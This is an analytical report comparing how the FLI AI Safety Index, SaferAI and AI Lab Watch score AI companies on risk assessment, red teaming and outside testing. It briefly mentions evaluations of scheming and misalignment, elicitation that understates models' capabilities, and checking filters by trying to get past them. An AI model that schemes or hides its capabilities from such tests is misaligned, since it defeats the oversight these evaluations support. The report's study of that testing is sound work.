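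The two full sets of answers contain details that developers rarely put in a system card. OpenAI gave some testers a helpful-only version of the model, while Google DeepMind's testers used one with the relevant safety filters switched off. At both companies, the longest access lasted between two and three weeks, and testers had higher usage limits than ordinary customers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It listed the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it, but did not list Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio. Google DeepMind also pays its testers, and both companies say that payment doesn't depend on the results.

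Both companies keep some control over what the public learns from testers. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, but they can publish freely if they repeat the work on the released model. OpenAI also decides what goes into its system card. Google DeepMind publishes its own high-level summaries. OpenAI missed a point in the 2025 Transparency Index for leaving out these kinds of terms, so the survey reveals information that documents alone may not.

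The survey material also has some errors. The form's list of frontier models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although companies answered for newer ones. One question was whether a company had changed its model after the final round of safety tests, since a change can introduce weaknesses that no tester saw. The answer printed under OpenAI's name is about Gemini 3.1 Pro and is identical to Google DeepMind's, so it is almost certainly a copying mistake. According to the grading sheet, OpenAI released the same version it tested.

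Google DeepMind answered that question by ticking the option stating that it had described all later changes in the model's documentation, but it added a note that the model card for 3.1 Pro did not mention them. The grading sheet repeats the option without the note, which made Google DeepMind's disclosure look better than it was. Reviewers could find the note in the full survey answers, and Google DeepMind called the changes "very minor".

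### The 2026 grades and the reasons for them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for Risk Assessment. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

Three companies received a C+ in this domain, with OpenAI ranked first among them. The Future of Life Institute attributes OpenAI's lead to a broader set of evaluations and a more varied group of outside testers. The scorecard gives no numerical score for the domain, but since all three companies are within the C+ range, the lead must be less than 0.4 of a grade point. Anthropic led the other five domains.

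Two reviewers singled out OpenAI for the breadth of the risks it covered. This is slightly odd because the grading sheets list evidence for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in all five risk areas, but none for OpenAI on manipulation. The panel counted the same omission against Meta. The reviewers may have meant the number of tests within each area, where OpenAI does well, with nine entries for biological and chemical risks alone, but this isn't clear from the published comments. The evidence shows OpenAI's advantage in external testing more clearly.

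One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong evaluations of automated AI research, scheming and misalignment, but the panel noted its "minimal external footprint". Google DeepMind scored lower for reporting its results in less detail. Meta had run more tests than before, internally and with outsiders. For xAI, a reviewer complained of "gaping holes", including a lack of data on AI research and weak elicitation. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess at the other four companies, so their grades largely reflect missing disclosure.

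The panel's criticisms of the leaders go beyond disclosure. One reviewer objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test. Open-ended red teaming could partly address this complaint, but none of the six indicators is devoted to it. Reviewers could still take it into account, because the sheets quote a passage in the EU's code of practice that calls for open-ended testing, and a few entries mention such tests.

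Reviewers also faulted the whole industry for lacking uplift trials and independent review, and questioned how independent paid testers can be. The report's summary of their views cites payments by OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a limit on independence, but criticises other companies more vaguely for disclosing too little. Full survey answers can therefore give reviewers more to criticise. OpenAI, for example, also disclosed that outsiders finished their tests only after many of its own staff were already using the model, and the panel criticised it for leaving that period largely unassessed. The report describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose this timing, but Meta had too. Meta's timing was better because its outside tests were complete before broad internal use began.

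### Risk Assessment from 2024 to 2026

The index has had four editions. In the first, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (Future of Life Institute, 2024), seven reviewers graded six companies. The institute's press release, *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024), lists the companies as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Risk Assessment was already one of the six domains.

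United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* lists some of the first edition's overall grades: a C for Anthropic, a D+ each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a D- for xAI. These grades also cover matters such as governance and existential safety, so they cannot be used as Risk Assessment grades. The second edition came out in July 2025. In the third, in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI and Z.ai had shared more about how they assessed risks than they had in July.

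The two latest editions use the same six Risk Assessment indicators. The table shows their domain and overall grades, with the number of indicators used for each.

| | Risk Assessment, Winter 2025 | Risk Assessment, Summer 2026 | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 6 | 6 | 35 | 37 |
| Anthropic | B | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | B | C+ | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
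| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D | D+ | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D | D- | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not included | F | Not included | F (0.33) |

Of the eight companies in both editions, six received lower Risk Assessment grades, Google DeepMind kept its grade, and only Meta improved. Much of this does not show in the overall grades. Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade dropped from a B to a C+, a fall of between 0.3 and 1.0 grade points, but its overall score barely moved because its grades rose in other areas, such as Current Harms and Governance.

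There is some evidence that Z.ai tested its models less well in 2026, though the same may not be true of companies in general. In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. Six months later, Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no external testing of its new model before release.

For Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the reviewers may have become stricter. Both companies got a D in Winter 2025, when the institute was already urging them to publish system cards and basic model evaluations. Their sheets were still empty in 2026, and they got an F. On the written scale, an F fits a company with no visible evaluations better than a D does, so the earlier grade may have been generous.

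The panel also changed between the editions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, Robert Trager joined, and the other six reviewers stayed. Because not every reviewer grades every domain, replacing even one could change a company's grade. If five people graded Risk Assessment and a reviewer who gave a company a D replaced one who had given it a B, the company's average would fall by 0.4. That would be enough to turn a B- into a C+ without any change in how the company tested its models.

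The evidence also changed in 2026. The survey asked more precisely about the ties between companies and their outside testers, which may have made some testing look less independent than before. Meta answered the survey this time and xAI did not. Most companies also had a new flagship model. The two indicators added in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, belong to Current Harms, so they affect comparisons of the overall grade but not of Risk Assessment.

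Anthropic's and OpenAI's drop from a B to a C+ is weak evidence that their testing declined. Comparing the grading sheets for two models would be more informative, because the sheets show whether a particular trial or outside tester disappeared.

### Can an advocacy group grade the companies it criticises?

In its two-page summary of the 2026 results, the Future of Life Institute describes the index's aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The institute urges Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore earlier commitments to pause development if their models become too dangerous. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. Both are in the Information Sharing domain, so they can affect a company's overall grade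 but not its Risk Assessment grade.

The Future of Life Institute says its staff don't assign the index's grades, though a company with a poor grade could reasonably object that its critic chose the questions, gathered the evidence and picked the reviewers. The institute selects reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and the 2026 panel volunteered. It also publishes the grading sheets and survey answers. According to the institute, its president, Max Tegmark, told the public when the index began to pay close attention to the reviewers because of their decades of combined experience.

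This addresses the worry about reviewers' financial interests better than the worry about their opinions. Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. In statements published with the 2026 results, David Krueger, who founded the organisation Evitable, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous", and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accused companies of planning to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. People who know a lot about AI risk often have strong views on it, so a panel of experts without such views might be hard to find. Still, the institute chose this panel, and because the reviewers' grades are confidential, readers cannot check whether the outspoken members mark more harshly than the others.

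A severe panel would probably lower every company's grade without changing the order much. The gap between OpenAI and Mistral doesn't depend on the panel's severity, since anyone can look up what each company has published about its tests. Whether OpenAI deserves a C+ or a B for the same evidence depends much more on who is on the panel. Publishing the evidence has also exposed the institute's mistakes, including those about Meta's bug bounty and the timing of its outside tests.

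## How do SaferAI's ratings treat red teaming in safety frameworks?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the best risk-assessment grades from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers in 2026, but all three score 0% for open-ended red teaming in SaferAI's ratings. Both results can be right, because SaferAI's scorers read only safety frameworks. They looked for a commitment to search for risks that nobody has listed yet and found none in these three companies' frameworks. A company could run such a search before every release and still score 0% if its framework didn't commit to it.

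### From red teaming to promises of red teaming

SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, covered red teaming itself. According to the press report *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, SaferAI assessed companies' technical efforts to find flaws in their models and their strategies for modelling threats and reducing risk. It drew on all public documents, including system cards and research papers, and graded companies out of 5. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI counted a grade above 4 as strong risk management and concluded that every company was far from it.

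By July 2025, SaferAI had stopped giving credit for anything outside the frameworks. One reason is that a research paper may describe a practice the company has since dropped. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give two more reasons in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the latest version of SaferAI's paper. Some companies publish far more than others, so counting everything could favour large companies. System cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

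SaferAI adapted the current scheme's 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four dimensions:

- **Risk identification** covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and models of how a risk could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk a company will accept and the thresholds at which it must act.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards and continued testing.
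- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them.

With twelve companies, this comes to 780 scores. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. For each score, SaferAI publishes the supporting quotations, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a reader who disagrees with a company's 0% can check what the scorers found in its framework.

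### What 0% and 100% mean

Scorers choose from seven values: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the matter, 10% means it acknowledges the matter with almost no detail, and 100% means the company meets the criterion to the highest possible standard. The values are closer together at the two ends because SaferAI thinks distinguishing nothing from almost nothing takes more precision than distinguishing between middling answers. In the latest version, every score for open-ended red teaming is either 0% or 10%.

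A framework is a statement of policy and can't show that anyone has implemented it, so the wording of SaferAI's scale is easy to misread. A score of 50% calls for "evidence of partial implementation" and 100% for exemplary implementation, and Semafor explained the top score to its readers in similar terms. A score of 100% for red teaming would show only that a company had described a thorough programme in full.

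### The criteria on open-ended red teaming

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which uses SaferAI's indicators to grade frameworks, published a sheet with the scores and weights for five companies. The sheet divides open-ended red teaming into five criteria, two for the company's own team and three for outsiders. The points in the table are calculated from the weights.

| Criterion, July 2025 | Points it can add to the total | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
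|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: adequate method, including resources, time and access to the model | 2.45 | 0% | 0% |
| Internal: expertise to identify hazards | 1.05 | 10% | 0% |
| Third parties: expertise to identify hazards | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Third parties: adequate resources, time and access | 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| Third parties: no interference with their findings | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| **All open-ended red teaming** | **5** | **3%** | **0%** |

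Risk identification makes up 25% of the total score, and open-ended red teaming makes up 20% of risk identification. A company that went from 0% to 100% on all five red teaming criteria would therefore add 5 points to its total (0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05). Internal work accounts for 70% of those 5 points, and method accounts for 70% of the internal share, so a perfect score for internal method would add 2.45 points (5 × 0.7 × 0.7). OpenAI's 3% score for open-ended red teaming added about 0.15 points to its total.

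The latest version of the paper keeps the main weights: 25% for risk identification, 20% of that for open-ended red teaming, and a 70–30 split between internal and third-party work. However, it merges the five criteria into two, one for internal teams and one for third parties. Internal method no longer has its own 2.45 points and is instead scored within the internal criterion, which is worth 3.5 points.

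To do well on either criterion, a company has to commit to a process dedicated to finding unknown risks before it deploys a model. It also has to explain what expertise the team doing this work needs and has, how much time, access and other resources the team will get, and why those are enough. The team can look for new kinds of risk or for changes in familiar ones. As an example of a change, SaferAI describes a model that can take in much longer texts and so becomes better at tasks it was never trained for, which could make a known risk more serious.

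The open-ended red-teaming score no longer covers whether third parties are free from interference. The latest version has a criterion for this under risk treatment, where it can add only 0.19 of a point. The methodology is only roughly constant, although Stelling and colleagues say they keep it fixed so that readers can track companies over time. There are still 65 criteria, as in July, but the number under risk identification has fallen from twelve to nine.

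SaferAI sets the weights by its own assessment of how important each criterion is, and others might well choose differently. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* gives its criteria no separate weights, and lists this as a weakness because the criteria are unlikely to matter equally. SaferAI gives searching for unknown risks half the weight of classifying known ones. That seems low, since Stelling and colleagues also describe identifying risks as a foundation for the rest of risk management and treat the lack of such searches as one of the industry's main gaps.

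Five points can still change the companies' ranking, because most totals are low and close together. If NVIDIA wrote a perfect commitment to open-ended red teaming, its total would rise from 16% to 21%, and it would pass xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. OpenAI would pass Anthropic if it did the same.

### Outside testing elsewhere in the scheme

Several other criteria concern red teaming or outsiders who check a company's tests, and together they can add more to the total score than open-ended red teaming. The table shows the most each criterion can add, calculated from the weights in the latest version, and the best score any company got on it.

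| Criterion | Points it can add | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming findings feed into the company's risk models | 0.6 | 10% (NVIDIA) |
| Third parties validate the risk models | 2 | 50% (Anthropic, G42, xAI) |
| Third parties verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | Up to 4.4, as an alternative | 25% (OpenAI, G42) |
| Third parties vet the methods for testing risk levels | 0.75 | 25% (G42, Magic) |
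| Third parties repeat those tests or run their own | 0.75 | 50% (Anthropic) |
| Third parties vet the methods for monitoring safeguards | 1.5 | 50% (OpenAI) |
| Third parties repeat the safeguard tests or run their own | 1.5 | 50% (Anthropic) |
| The company does not interfere with outside evaluators' reports | 0.19 | 0% |
| External auditors review risks, controls and compliance | 2.5 | 90% (G42) |

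The third row works differently from the others. SaferAI normally scores safeguards against misuse by how precisely the company defines them and how well it shows that they will be enough. If a company commits to strong outside verification, such as external red teaming of the safeguards, and scores higher on that, SaferAI uses that score instead. A firm, detailed commitment to external red teaming could therefore earn all 4.4 points by itself.

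So far this route has not raised any developer's score. OpenAI and G42 each scored 25% for outside verification, which both left to their own discretion, but the normal route gave OpenAI 40% and G42 30%. Anthropic's 10%, for saying it would seek outside input, made no difference either.

The tiny weight on interference is hard to defend, because if a company can suppress or rewrite an outside report, readers have little reason to trust what it publishes about the tests. All twelve companies scored 0% on this criterion, and a company that gave outside evaluators complete freedom to publish would gain less than a fifth of a point.

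### The results for twelve companies

Nine of the twelve companies score 0% on open-ended red teaming. The paper's text reports eight, with the rest at 10%, but its full results table shows nine zeros and two scores of 7%. The table below uses the full results.

| Company | Open-ended red teaming | Risk identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 26% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 32% | 33% |
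| G42 | 7% | 17% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 23% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 7% | 19% |
| Amazon | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 22% | 17% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 7% | 8% |

The main text gives five of these companies a total one point lower, including 34% for Anthropic and 21% for Meta. These differences are unrelated to red teaming. All the scores predate SaferAI's July 2026 update, so current scores may differ.

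Amazon scores highest on open-ended red teaming because of one short passage, which describes a network of internal and external red teamers who are "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". The scorers took this as a sign that Amazon knows red teamers can find something new. They gave Amazon only 10% because it does not commit to a process for finding new risks or explain its method. G42 also indicates that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks". Neither company says anything similar about external teams, so each has 10% on the internal criterion, 0% on the external one and 7% overall.

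These differences are too small to rank companies by. Amazon's lead over Anthropic on this item amounts to half a point of the total score. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would score just over 50% overall but only 10% on open-ended red teaming, because no company has yet made a serious commitment to it.

Meta's 0% is also a little misleading. Its framework describes workshops and regular threat modelling with experts, and allows for adding "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments. SaferAI credits this under another heading, monitoring for new risks after deployment, which is worth 1.25 points. Meta scores 75% there in the full results. Such workshops can find risks that nobody had listed, but they differ from having people probe a new model before release.

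OpenAI's score fell from 3% in July to 0% in the latest version, apparently without any change in its framework. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that updated their frameworks during the analysis. The drop more likely came from the merger of the criteria and the scorers' reassessment. Other scores changed much more, with OpenAI's for classifying known risks rising from 30% to 63% and Meta's for risk modelling falling from 69% to 41%. A change of a few points between versions is therefore poor evidence that a company has changed its policy.

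### Why scores fell after 2024

The 2024 grades out of 5 and the 2025 percentages are based on different documents, so converting the grades to percentages would not make them comparable. A company whose 2025 percentage looks worse than its 2024 grade may have lost credit for its system cards, weakened its framework, or both. The change of method alone could lower the score of a company that described its red teaming thoroughly in its system cards but briefly in its framework.

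However, some of the weakening was real, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both lost points for changes to their frameworks. Anthropic's first framework had a more detailed procedure for escalating problems and mentioned planning for a pause in developing larger models. The company also narrowed the kinds of insider threat its security had to withstand, a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the model that would have needed the stronger protection. Google DeepMind replaced evaluations on a set schedule with "regular" ones, and made its safety measures depend on the rest of the industry adopting them too.

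Unlike the other two companies' losses, OpenAI's had a lot to do with open-ended red teaming. Its first Preparedness Framework included a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new categories of risk as they emerged, and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. OpenAI later removed this passage, and SaferAI says the company would have scored higher on risk identification if it had kept it. The passage was close to the commitment to open-ended red teaming that nearly every company now scores zero for lacking.

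The published figures don't show how much of any fall in a company's score comes from the new method. SaferAI's summary of each company lists the changes that lowered its score, but not by how many points. Under the weights, ignoring evidence of open-ended red teaming in system cards can lower a company's total by at most 5 points, although the same rule also excludes evidence on outside testing and other matters. To isolate the new method's effect, SaferAI would have to score the 2024 frameworks by the 2025 criteria.

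### Should red teaming count if a company hasn't promised it?

The main problem with scoring commitments is that a developer may get no credit for work it has already published, as SaferAI's own sources show. SaferAI's criteria come from a 2025 proposal by its founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues. According to Stelling and colleagues, that proposal cites the model card for OpenAI's GPT-4o as a foundation for searching for hazards in a structured way. OpenAI still scores 0% because its framework doesn't promise equivalent work.

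The three companies with any points, Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA, are all outside the group of five that SaferAI regards as leading in model capabilities. Companies outside that group hold the top scores on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that smaller or less advanced developers may have good practices that the leaders could learn from. They also suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they promise, and so can publish ambitious commitments more easily. Neither explanation is needed for red teaming, where a commitment of a sentence or two was enough for the top score.

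A company can also lose credit for a commitment by putting it in a document that SaferAI doesn't score. In December 2025, Anthropic published a second policy, its Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI scored only the Responsible Scaling Policy because it considered that policy more comprehensive, so a commitment to open-ended red teaming in the Frontier Compliance Framework would not have counted.

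Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong internal practices can score below one with weaker practices but clearer documents. They respond that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but they see that exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. They conclude that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

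This is a good defence of the score as a judgement on a document, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether testers have searched a particular model for unexpected dangers. A system card that describes such a search is better evidence of that than any promise to do one.

Commitments have the advantage of applying to models that don't exist yet, whereas a system card describes the tests of one model, and the company is free to do less for the next. Scoring frameworks can also reveal a retreat before it affects any model. In February 2025, xAI committed in its framework to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it had removed the commitment and said only that it "may" give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications. SaferAI lowered several of xAI's scores on outside checks because of the change, which someone reading only the system card for xAI's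 current model could easily have missed.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company said that red teaming would inform updates to its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. Under version 3.0, it "may" update the safety case if monitoring after release suggests it should. Google DeepMind may still be red-teaming its models as before, but outsiders now have a weaker commitment to hold it to.

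The content of a framework also matters to outsiders because written commitments have begun to have legal consequences. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to supply a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. This gives companies a reason to leave commitments out. A developer that promised open-ended red teaming before every release could be fined for skipping it once, while one that did the same work without promising it would not face that risk. SaferAI would give the first developer the higher score, which rewards it somewhat for accepting the liability.

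It is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, and vague promises will be the hardest to enforce. Amazon's description of its red teamers is the best in the ratings, but it leaves out when they will test a model, for how long, and what they will look for, so it is difficult to see how Amazon could violate it.

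## How did AI Lab Watch score companies' risk assessment?

On AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman gave companies credit for the tests they ran, whereas SaferAI gives none for tests a company has run but not promised. He also argued that even the leading companies' test reports mostly failed to justify their safety claims. He last updated the site in September 2025, so its scores reflect how companies tested models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, not current ones.

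### Two scorecards by one person

Stein-Perlman launched the first scorecard on 30 April 2024. He wrote in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) that the project had no funding or institutional ties. He reported in *Questions for labs* that he had raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48 after feedback from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked there. No other company had sent him substantive corrections by then. Each correction may have been right, but if only one company sends them, its score can rise while similar mistakes about its competitors remain.

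The 2025 rebuild replaced the content, so Anthropic's drop from 48% to 27% doesn't mean the company got worse. The table shows the scores on AI Lab Watch as of 13 July 2025, two months before the last update.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
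| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
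| **Overall** | 100% | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Stein-Perlman weighted the categories by their current importance for safety and by how informative his criteria were about them. Risk assessment has the largest weight, 27%. OpenAI scored 32% in it, which contributed 8.6 of the company's 17 points overall. Sharing information on risks, the category closest to disclosure, has a weight of 8%. xAI got most of its 3% total from that category and almost nothing for its tests.

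### What he wanted companies to do

The risk assessment category has two parts, and red teaming can contribute to both. Companies should use tests and human uplift trials to find out whether their models have dangerous capabilities, or how close they are to having them. They should also prepare to check whether models will behave well in high-stakes situations.

Stein-Perlman had described his standards for capability tests in more detail eight months before the rebuild, in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024). He wanted developers to read transcripts of failed attempts to see whether the model lacked the ability or had failed because of a fixable problem, such as a fault in the test software. He accepted easier tests for models that were far from dangerous. If a model can't pass an easy version of a hacking test, the developer has little reason to run the hard one. But the developer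 must have the hard one ready, or be prepared to pause, by the time the model might be close to dangerous.

He asked companies to report their results and methods in enough detail that others could check the tests and suggest improvements. Where publication would be dangerous or spoil a test, companies could share the details privately with governments, other developers and outside evaluators, and perhaps publish a small, partly random sample with transcripts. For red teaming, this seems better than full publication because readers would see some real attacks without getting a complete guide to carrying them out.

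He also wanted a few important outside evaluators to get better access before release. In September 2024, he thought Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all doing poorly on this, and that Google DeepMind was the worst. He still ranked Google DeepMind first overall for its tests, because it covered more threats and reported its methods and results better. OpenAI came second, with Anthropic level or slightly behind.

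By July 2025, AI Lab Watch ranked Anthropic first on risk assessment, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. Some of the change from the 2024 ranking may reflect new models and new reports, but the 2025 category is also broader than the earlier ranking. Stein-Perlman endorsed the 2024 ranking only weakly and said he had not worked out which tests were good, though test quality might matter more than everything he had compared. The reversal is therefore poor evidence that Google DeepMind's testing declined.

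### Do the results support the claims?

Two weeks after launching the new scorecard, Stein-Perlman published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). His main complaint was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results and a conclusion about safety but usually didn't explain how they drew the conclusion from the results.

The clearest case is OpenAI's assessment of whether o3 could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI claimed that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". A model that could do this would cross OpenAI's threshold for high risk, so the claim implied that o3 was still below it.

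As evidence, OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI called it close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

These results look like evidence that o3 could help a novice. OpenAI may have had a good reason to think otherwise, such as that written questions don't show whether a beginner could carry out the laboratory work, even with excellent advice. But it gave no reason, and it didn't name a result that would have changed its mind, so readers can't tell whether any score on these tests would have led it to declare the model high-risk. Stein-Perlman concluded only that the results didn't rule out the possibility that o3 was dangerous.

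Someone checking only whether a report exists would find no problem. OpenAI published the numbers, and its o3 documents earned it the Transparency Index's point for risk evaluation. A scorer can find the gap between the numbers and the conclusion only by deciding what numbers would support that conclusion. This requires some knowledge of the tests, and two knowledgeable people may decide differently.

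Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in five other cases.

| Company and risk | Conclusion | Published evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, biological and similar weapons | Gemini 2.5 Pro does not consistently get users through the key stages | Results on six multiple-choice tests | A comparison with human performance, and a result that would change the conclusion |
| Anthropic, biological weapons | Claude Sonnet 4 is below the threshold for stronger safeguards | Various results, many with thresholds | What most thresholds mean, and which tests decided the matter |
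| OpenAI, hacking | Its models do not succeed often enough in professional-level challenges | Its Deep Research agent solved 70% of them | The score that would indicate danger |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Its models lack dangerous capabilities | Results low enough to make this plausible | The thresholds |
| Anthropic, hacking | Claude Opus 4 lacks dangerous capabilities | It did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks | The actual results, although Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three |

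Anthropic also stressed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous. But Sonnet 4 could be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

The first row matters most for red-team disclosure. Google DeepMind said it had done open-ended red teaming, which here meant free-form testing for a known danger, not a search for unlisted risks. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, which announced a companion site to the scorecard, Stein-Perlman suggested that this testing was the main basis for the company's conclusion. Google DeepMind reported its scores on the multiple-choice tests but gave no details of the red teaming.

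### Tests that make models look weaker

Stein-Perlman's other complaint was poor elicitation. Meta had concluded from low scores on its hacking tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt the field in their present state. Other researchers reran the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. According to Stein-Perlman, the model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests couldn't have shown that.

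The number of attempts matters too. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will usually fail if it gets one attempt, but it has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65). Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of automated AI research, then recalculated it with multiple attempts and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic still allowed one attempt on such tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, reasoning that if a model succeeds one time in ten, a developer could probably improve it quite easily.

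His example from Anthropic's own results is less certain. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 21% on some AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, but 51% when METR did. Anthropic warned that the figures weren't directly comparable because the infrastructure differed. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but he acknowledged that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he hadn't looked into it.

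He also called his examples cherry-picked and said public information didn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that poor elicitation can make an enormous difference to a score. They give weaker support to his general claim that models' reported capabilities are substantially below their real ones, because nobody knows how typical the examples are.

In forum replies to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, one reader asked who gets to decide what counts as a good test. Another defended Anthropic's very high thresholds, arguing that current tests make models look more useful than they are because they don't require long-term memory or continuous learning. That is a reasonable argument against alarm when a model outscores experts on a test. But Stein-Perlman wanted the companies to make such arguments themselves, and the second reader agreed that Anthropic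 should have explained its reasoning.

Stein-Perlman was unsure how much this mattered. He wrote under the heading "So what?" that he didn't expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or their decisions about training and release very much.

By August 2025, the companies had changed their arguments. They were now relying on filters to block dangerous answers and on security to stop extremists from stealing the models, as Stein-Perlman described in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He thought some companies' filters seemed adequate when switched on, though it was unclear whether they were always on, and he found other companies' measures opaque. Relying on filters makes red teaming more important, because the obvious way to check a filter is to try to get past it.

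### Objections to the scorecards

The first scorecard drew more detailed criticism than the second. One reader objected that it penalised companies for releasing model weights, the files that let anyone run a model, when it wasn't clear that doing so was harmful. A company could meet one criterion by naming a test result that would make it stop releasing weights. But other criteria called for measures such as identity checks on users, which a company can't enforce once anyone can download the model.

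Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw. He thought companies should also get credit for showing they were ready to add such measures when models became dangerous enough, though he doubted the change would affect any company's score. The 2025 misuse category is closer to this view because it covers preparations to prevent catastrophic misuse of models offered through a company's own servers, once those models can enable catastrophic harm.

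The same critic complained that a company got twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (research into supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors) as for red teaming, even though outsiders could assess red teaming. He also found it odd that Microsoft got 1% for risk assessment after promising the White House that it would test its models. This second objection is weaker, because a promise doesn't show that Microsoft did the testing, and the critic himself described voluntary commitments as easily breakable.

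Buck recalls in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that AI Lab Watch, whose scores were based on public information, initially gave Google a poor score for security because it disclosed little, and that some Google DeepMind staff then found the site less credible. Stein-Perlman shared the impression that Google's security was better than its competitors', but couldn't find objective criteria to capture it. Buck points out that if scorers instead use their best guess when a company discloses little, a company with unusually poor practices does better by staying silent. Scorers face the same choice when a developer says little about its red teaming.

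Objections to the rebuilt scorecard were mostly about its percentages. In the replies to *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Hatfield-Dodds asked why a site meant mainly as a collection of information had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any substitute. Another commenter, who had helped design the site, said they showed readers where companies differed most. Anders Lindström, who had asked about the 37%, thought it silly to score companies by guesswork, and nobody in the thread answered his question.

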